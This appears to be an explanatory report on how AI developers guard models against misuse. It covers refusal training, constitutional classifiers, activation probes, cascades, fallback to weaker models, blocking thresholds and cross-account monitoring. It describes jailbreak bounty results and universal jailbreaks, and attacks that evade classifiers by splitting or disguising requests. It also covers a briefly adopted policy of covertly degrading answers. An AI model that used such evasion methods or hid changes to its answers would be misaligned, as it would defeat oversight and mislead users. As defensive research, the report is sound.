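| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use, handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
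| Harmless, not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. It refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The extra safeguards are very unlikely to have made Astra more permissive, so the difference from OpenAI's result must come largely from the prompts and the grading. OpenAI measured whether the model followed OpenAI's own policy, which a careful partial answer can do. SecureBio decided for itself which requests should be refused, and counted a response as a refusal only if the system blocked it or the answer contained nothing of substance. Some of the 17.1% that Astra didn't refuse may be requests that OpenAI is willing to have it answer.

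Some of Astra's apparently large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 66.2% on SecureBio's test, may come from turning on OpenAI's biology filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI had turned those filters off for the assessment it describes. If the 66.2% comes from the same round of testing, it measures the trained model alone.

The cyber results indicate more roughly what the outer layers add. On its own, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. However, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures.

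The two parts don't necessarily improve together. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than previous models' safeguards did. But in biology, the trained model was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5, as the table shows. Anthropic likewise described Claude Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5's.

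At Anthropic, the outer layers of safeguards can largely determine what users see. The testing company Vals AI found that the full Fable 5 system refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Because these were benchmark questions, the result is better evidence of overblocking than of how well the system catches attackers.

OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to miss the same requests, although both enforce the same company's policy.

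### Requests that refusals miss

Refusal training has to work on prompts unlike any in the training data, but it often fails to. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) examined why, and proposed training models to reason through guidelines so that they draw on relevant knowledge they already have. The method helped against unfamiliar attacks, but it still did worse than the best existing safety training on some of them.

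A developer can always train a model to refuse more, but it will then refuse more legitimate requests too. In Anthropic's cyber tests of its programming tool, Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Astra's biology answers were safer, but its needless refusals also rose slightly.

Better training does little to prevent misuse that is split into innocent-looking steps. OpenAI's threat analysis for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. Each step may be something an engineer or a student could reasonably ask for, so a model that sees only that step has no reason to refuse. For biology, OpenAI is somewhat reassured because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, which gives refusals, blocks and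 bans many chances to stop the attacker. That works only if someone connects the attempts, which a model usually cannot do from a single conversation.

Removing refusals by fine-tuning is also cheap. Clifford cites a study that reversed the safety training of several of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under $200. Companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model face a similar problem, but they can screen the customers and their training data, and compare the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning.

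## Classifiers that check conversations as they happen

Safety classifiers are meant to catch what refusal training misses. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally gave hazardous biological details without its outer safeguards. The systems that do best on SecureBio's test refuse over 90% of high-risk biology prompts, and they combine these outer safeguards with refusal training.

### From a written list to a filter

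Anthropic gives an unusually detailed account of how it builds such classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The process begins with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. The paper's example for chemical weapons allows listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production. Without the allowed half of the list, the classifiers refuse too many harmless questions.

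A language model with no refusal training then uses the list to generate training data. It writes questions for every category, with harmful and harmless answers, and a second model removes any refusals. The team expands this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add attacks that another program generates and harmless conversations from contractors. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate fresh data.

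The first version used this data to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer and, after every token, estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, instead of waiting for a check at the end.

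Sharma and colleagues built two versions of this system, and its best-known results are split between them. The first was a prototype. In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to make it answer ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it.

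The second version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of allowed content. It needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations in the sample. It blocked 95% of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, whereas refusal training alone blocked 14%. However, no human attackers had tried to break this version, and its constitution covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic. In January 2025, Anthropic's prototype had withstood human attackers, but only the second version was practical to use.

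In tests of the prototype on a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

One report from the bounty programme at first looked like a completely successful attack, but the team traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that attackers had found one universal jailbreak in a bounty programme for the first-generation system.

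### Reading the answer with the question

Further testing revealed a weakness in the two-classifier design. Each classifier saw only one side of the conversation, and some answers look harmless unless read alongside the question. Attacks that exploited this also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. However, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the loss varied so much between the two attacks that an attacker could probably find others that reduce capability less.

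Their solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the response in small batches, together with the prompt. It needed no special training because the team's existing input classifiers worked well when given both the prompt and the response.

To compare systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities. They define one as an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight test questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Bounty hunters found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

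The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because it used a larger model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to check outputs. Anthropic had previously checked them with a very small model.

### Checking cheaply first

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first classifier because it sends flagged conversations for a second check instead of refusing them.

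In the team's two-stage system, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is:

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that 0.433, or about 77%, even though the first classifier uses less compute per run than the second.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, since the updated second-stage classifier alone used a third of its predecessor's compute. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 implied by the rounded figures above.

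Bounty hunters found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of their attacks worked on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks against this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore shows only how well the system resisted the people who took part, and a well-equipped group could do better.

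### Reading the model's own activations

The first stage used 77% of the compute, so the obvious next step was to reduce that. A linear probe does this by reusing the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a token. Activations carry information about the text so far, including whether it looks harmful. In 2025, Anthropic had tested a related classifier that reused the model's activations and added only one layer of computation. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used about 25% as much compute as the model itself. The comparison used stored attacks, some of which people had written to beat other classifiers, so it did not show how well the method would work against people trying to beat it.

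The probe gives each token a score and converts the score into a probability:

*z*(*t*) = *W* · *ψ*(*t*) + *b*

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*(*t*)))

*t* is the token's position in the conversation, and *ψ*(*t*) is the list of activations at that token from all the layers, joined end to end. *W* is a list of weights of the same length, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. *b* is a constant, which the probe learns in training along with *W*. *z*(*t*) is the raw score, exp is the exponential function, and *p*(*t*) is the estimated probability that the conversation is harmful, based on everything up to token *t*.

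A single unusual token can produce a high score in a harmless conversation. During training, the team therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window:

*z̄*(*t*) = (*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − *M* + 1)) / *M*

*z̄*(*t*) is the smoothed score, which replaces *z*(*t*) in the probability formula, and *M* is the number of tokens in the window. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4 each. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the smoothed score is −3.25, which gives about 4%. In live use, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight instead of the window, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

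Training the probe raised another difficulty. Each training label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to judge it token by token. Two conversations may start identically and only one become dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in the opening is harmful. The team instead weighted the probe's errors at each position by:

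*w*(*t*) = exp(*z̄*(*t*)/*τ*) / (sum of exp(*z̄*(*s*)/*τ*) over all positions *s*)

*w*(*t*) is the weight at position *t*, and *τ*, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions with low scores count for very little, so the probe can rate the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm gets a heavy weight and a large penalty, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to interrupt an answer.

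The probe adds almost no computation. It performs about 377,000 calculations per token when the model has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. It outperformed the first-stage classifier from the earlier cascade and nearly matched the much larger second-stage classifier, but it flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging the probe's scores with the second-stage classifier's worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other.

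### The four systems compared

In the final system, which Anthropic calls production-grade, the probe scores every conversation and escalates about 5.5% to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated conversation is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic measured refusals by running the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month starting in December 2025.

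| System | Computation, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per thousand attack queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production grade (probe and classifier) | 3.5% | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

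The production-grade system costs about one-eighth as much as the two-stage cascade and one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and the evidence for these savings is convincing.

The evidence on robustness is weaker, because the discovery rates rest on very few vulnerabilities. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the production-grade system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Across the three newer systems, attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate. These results are better evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps than that the final system beats the two before it. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between bounty campaigns,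 which makes the rates harder to compare.

No attack on the production-grade system worked on all eight questions, and neither did any bounty attack on the two-stage cascade. However, outside experts did break the cascade.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests. That figure compares the new 0.05% with the 0.38 points from January 2025, which came from a different classifier and a different sample of traffic. In the table, refusals fall from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third, and the production-grade system refuses slightly more than either of the two systems before it. It refuses 500 requests per million, including any it was right to refuse.

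Combining the two papers gives a rough estimate of what the final system costs relative to the model it guards. If the last generation added 23.7% to the model's computation, and the new system needs 3.5% of that, then:

0.237 × 0.035 ≈ 0.008

The classifiers therefore add about 0.8% to compute. This is only an estimate, because the 23.7% was measured on earlier classifiers guarding an earlier model. Anthropic's own figure is roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less compute to run, since the second-stage classifier uses the same amount whichever model it protects.

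### Moving to cybersecurity

All of these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July 2026, Anthropic was also using classifiers to restrict cybersecurity work on Fable 5, with requests sorted into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and allow benign ones, such as debugging and log analysis. The other two categories are high-risk and low-risk dual-use work. Anthropic blocks high-risk work, including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), until it can better identify legitimate users. It tries to allow much of the low-risk work, but blocks a large fraction of it as a safety margin.

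Some of these boundaries depend on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic treats searching for software flaws as low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find the same flaws, and as high-risk otherwise. A classifier trained on this rule will become outdated as competitors improve, even if Fable does not change.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks for topic instead of harm. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, called a safety reasoner, compares the conversation with a written list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. Recognizing a topic is presumably easier than recognizing a disguised attack, but this design also sends harmless biology questions to the second stage, which takes more compute.

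GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra also have activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probes do. If a classifier detects signs of a harmful answer, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the answer, then either resumes or ends it permanently. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

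OpenAI tested the cascade on difficult examples that experts had checked, and reported its recall, meaning the share of harmful examples that it caught.

| Domain | From the prompt | From the response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures seem to count an example as caught if either check catches it. If so, and if both checks were tested on the same examples, they miss many of the same ones. If their failures were independent, the two checks together would miss about 5% of the cybersecurity examples (0.251 × 0.202). They actually miss 19.4%, barely fewer than the response check misses alone. In biology, the expected figure would be 1.3%, and the actual figure is 5.2%.

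AISI attacked the full system over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. AISI's testers had advantages that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live access to the classifiers' decisions. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept the classifiers and let its monitoring use more context for users it considers high-risk.

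### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which covered only prompts, not the model's answers.

The main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several software projects, but training probes on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Probes trained only on short prompts could fail badly on long ones. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests in long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands.

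Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this problem but can cause many false alarms, since a longer prompt has more chances to contain a misleading token. One probe of this type caught every harmful long prompt but also flagged 44% of the harmless ones. The researchers' preferred probe combines the two methods by calculating a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and using the highest of those averages. Without any training on long prompts, it missed 3% of the harmful ones and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

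Kramár and colleagues also tested a probe with a running average, a method Anthropic researchers had proposed in 2025. It missed only 1.7% of the harmful long prompts but flagged 13.6% of the harmless ones. This result does not apply directly to Anthropic's production-grade system, because the probe in that system is better trained. However, Cunningham and colleagues limited the conversations in their probe experiments to 20,000 tokens, so they do not show how well their probe handles much longer ones.

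Google DeepMind's cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a larger language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, and the margins of uncertainty were wide enough that the ranking could change.

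The probes did much worse against attacks designed to avoid detection. When another model rewrote harmful requests to disguise them, the preferred probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The probe also flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and 11.5% of harmless longer conversations about security. The researchers argue that this resemblance between harmless and harmful requests makes cybersecurity especially hard for classifiers.

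## Choosing how much to block, and who is blocked by mistake

A classifier scores each request, and the company has to choose the score above which the system blocks it. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A better classifier makes this choice easier but can't remove it, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same request.

Dangerous requests are also extremely rare. Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are dangerous. The 10 is invented, since nobody knows the real number. A classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic, the rate Anthropic measured for its production-grade system, blocks 5,000 exchanges. Even if it catches all 10 dangerous ones, the other 4,990, or 99.8%, are harmless. At 0.38%, the increase in refusals Anthropic measured for its early 2025 version, the classifier blocks 38,000, of which at least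 37,990 are harmless.

If the classifier wrongly flagged more than ten of the ten million exchanges, or one in a million, fewer than half of the blocked exchanges would be dangerous. A block is therefore very weak evidence against the person who sent the request.

The stricter setting blocks 33,000 more exchanges. If it catches nine of the dangerous ones instead of eight, it stops one more attempt. Whether that is worth the extra blocking depends on how much harm that attempt would have caused.

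### When the lost use is worth it

Safeguards against misuse nearly always get in the way of legitimate use as well, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

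Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse / average effect on a caught use)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs in lost use.

In the example above, there is one misuse for every million uses. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of misuses, wrongly flags 0.05% of uses, and completely blocks everything it flags. The Targetedness Ratio is then 0.9 / 0.0005, or 1,800. Dividing that by a million gives 0.0018, so the product exceeds 1 if the average misuse does more than about 560 times as much harm as an ordinary exchange does good. If the flag rate is 0.38% and the classifier catches the same share of misuses, the break-even point rises to about 4,200 times.

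How much blocking the formula justifies depends mostly on the average harm from answering a dangerous request, and nobody has a good estimate of that average. It has to include all the requests where the answer would have made no difference, because the person lacked laboratory skills or could have got the same help elsewhere. Using the harm of a pandemic instead would make either condition easy to meet, and the formula would then justify blocking almost anything.

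Anderljung and Hazell also give a rougher test, under which restricting a capability makes most sense when misuse would be very harmful, acting later would not be enough, and the restriction can spare most legitimate users. Societies usually act later. The police, for example, mostly investigate crimes that have already happened, when they can see what someone did and not just what that person asked. Nuclear weapons are an exception because they are so hard to defend against that governments try to keep the capability itself from spreading.

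Biological weapons resemble nuclear ones in this respect. Cyberattacks resemble them less, because defenders can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws first. By this reasoning, a company should accept more false positives in biology than in cybersecurity. Anderljung and Hazell add that blocking a user can also harm other people. For example, society becomes less able to scrutinise frontier models if academics lose access to them.

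### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic chose an unusually strict cut-off for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a cybersecurity request had to look very clearly safe to get past the classifiers. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests it blocks, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin leaves room for classifier errors, so fewer harmful requests get through. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway, and would have to get much further to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

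The margin overlaps heavily with the low-risk dual-use work in Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity requests. Anthropic gives examples of each:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sabotaging a power or water system, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols | Allow in part |
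| Benign | Installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Security professionals do high-risk work every day, and even some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, are routine for defenders. Whether high-risk work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier can't establish either from the text of a request, wherever the cut-off is set.

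Anthropic also widened the margin after launch. When a reported bypass led to the model's suspension in June 2026, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new version would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. But it said the bypass had exposed only abilities that weaker models also had. The new classifier therefore inconvenienced programmers for a very small gain in security, though it may have mattered more for getting the model back online.

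### Answering with a weaker model

Anthropic makes false positives less disruptive by passing flagged requests to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Users are notified when this happens. Developers who use Fable through its API get a refusal and a reason for it, unless they turn this fallback on.

In the formula above, fallback reduces the average effect on a caught use. If the weaker model's answer is worth four-fifths as much as Fable's, a false positive loses the user only a fifth of the answer's value, and the break-even point falls from about 560 to about 110. But fallback works only if the weaker model gives attackers little help, because they receive its answers too. Presumably for this reason, Anthropic now sends flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sends offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

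At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover far more topics. The rate also varies widely between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and that the testers behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks, saw Fable decline about 35% of them.

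In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93.2% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond with fallback to Opus 4.8, and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus therefore correctly answered more than a third of the questions. As the weaker model, it may be a poorer substitute on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus, although the diverted tasks may have been harder.

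Fallback causes problems that these scores don't include. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the classifier again. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before the model writes anything. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks, but it also charges people it blocks by mistake.

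### Biology before and after August

At launch, the biology classifier blocked requests mostly for being about biology, whether or not they were dangerous. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

An anonymous, undated test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them. Fable's safeguards blocked 43:

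| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the test is too small to establish that school biology was blocked more often than virology, but it does show that the classifier wasn't separating coursework from dangerous research. The computer security result is harder to interpret because exam questions are very different from requests to attack a system.

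Most of these blocks followed from Anthropic's policy, so calling them classifier errors would be misleading. Anthropic knew it was blocking harmless biology requests, and says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Users outside biology got Fable 5 sooner, while the blocks mostly affected biologists and students.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier. Its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then retrained the classifier on data updated to match, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

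In the company's tests, the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now get Fable's help with understanding symptoms, interpreting lab results and studying biology, and clinicians also got more support.

A company can always reduce false positives by raising the cut-off, but it then misses more harmful requests. Retraining can do better because it changes which requests get high scores. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which is plausible given how crude the first version was. But the announcement doesn't include a miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether some of the 85% came from letting more harmful requests through.

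After the update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback in Fable 5. Anthropic's current guidance, which also covers the later Fable 5.2, still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. Better rules help when harmless requests look different from harmful ones, but for professional research Anthropic is relying on vetted access.

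### The safeguard users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard for requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the computer systems that train them. The model would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user, by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using slightly retrained parameters. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

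Anthropic's stated concern here was speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without adequate safeguards, rather than weapons or hacking. It was uncertain how severe the risk from those developers was, and noted that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same kind of research. Lambert accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, however frustrating, and asked why it had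 not used one here.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in biology and cybersecurity. The company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) reproduces its full statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. In it, Anthropic explains that a visible safeguard has to withstand probing by attackers, which takes time to achieve, while a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

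Anderljung and Hazell offer some support for Anthropic's original reasoning. They argue that such safeguards often work best when people don't know the details, and sometimes when people don't know the safeguards exist. They compare these safeguards to speed cameras, which lose much of their effect once drivers know where they are.

A company can keep its detection methods secret and still tell users when it has weakened an answer. Without that notice, someone flagged by mistake may build on bad advice or abandon a good idea because the model's version of it failed. They also can't report the error, so the developer loses a source of corrections and may underestimate its false positive rate. The likely harm from misuse was too uncertain to justify these drawbacks. However, Anthropic warned that making the interventions visible might mean more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

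### Whether safeguards help censors

The methods that block weapons requests can also block political ones. *Position*, the 2026 paper that warned about political filtering of training data, argues that safety researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. It cites reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which suggests a filter on its output.

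The technical part of the argument is correct. A classifier trained from written rules enforces whatever rules it is given, and Anthropic needed only several weeks to rewrite its biology rules and retrain. A government could order a company to write rules about politics and retrain its classifier in the same way.

It is less clear that safety research has made censorship much worse. China's rules for AI-generated content date from August 2023, well before Anthropic published its classifier method. Governments can also use keyword lists or ban foreign models, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also cites Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which began promoting Musk's political views. That apparently took only a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. These cases show that governments and companies control what models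 say, but not that safety research has made this much easier.

The objection applies most strongly to precision. A crude political filter blocks a lot of useful work, so false positives are a problem for a censor much as they are for Anthropic. A classifier that can block criticism of a leader but allow ordinary history questions reduces that problem and makes censorship harder to notice. Work on reducing needless blocks for biologists could therefore help censors too.

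The paper compares jailbreaks to the private networks that people use to get around internet censorship. Some people might conclude that jailbreaks should remain possible, even though a method that unlocks a model for dissidents may also unlock it for someone seeking a weapon. The paper recommends outside audits, standard tests for suppressed information and competition between models, rather than an end to safety research.

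Visible blocking makes such tests much easier. The anonymous tester could count Fable 5's blocked biology questions because each block produced an error message, while silently weakened answers would have been much harder to count.

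## Detecting misuse across many conversations

Refusal training and live classifiers usually cover only one conversation at a time, so they can miss a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking requests or spread over several accounts.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each read like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, requests made with stolen login details also look ordinary one at a time, so the developer has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed.

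Developers look for such patterns by reviewing stored activity. This is slower than blocking, but it can cover everything an account has done. Attackers also learn less from it, because they can tell immediately when a particular wording is blocked but can't see flags in a log.

### From a stored conversation to a banned account

Detecting misuse across conversations starts with storing them. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses, along with its classifiers' outputs on them, for up to 30 days. Dataconomy notes that opting out of training does not exempt ChatGPT users from monitoring.

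Automated systems then score the conversations and group them. Grouping by account catches a person who keeps making suspicious requests, but coordinated attackers may use many accounts, so developers also look for similar activity across accounts. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool that extracts attributes from each conversation and looks for trends. It can reveal attackers the company didn't know about, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024).

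A system that scores each step separately will miss misuse whose steps all look harmless, so detecting it requires another method. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe one in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, for models that operate a computer, where a single task may take hundreds of clicks. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can see what the account was doing overall. The paper presents the method as early research with room to improve.

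Human reviewers see only a tiny part of the traffic. When Anthropic searched the 133 million contractor exchanges whose flags it had failed to log, its staff read 62 flagged cases, according to The Next Web. That is about one exchange in two million. Anthropic could run this search only because it had kept the transcripts.

If reviewers confirm misuse, the company can ban the account, warn the authorities and other companies, and retrain its classifiers on what it found. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same period, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans.

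Those figures don't mean that 99.9% of the bans were correct. A legitimate user may switch to a competitor instead of appealing, while a spammer with hundreds of accounts has little reason to appeal any of them. The total also covers every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, so it gives little idea of how many people wanted help with weapons or hacking. A ban doesn't stop someone from opening another account unless the company checks identities.

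### Asking the model to rate its own conversation

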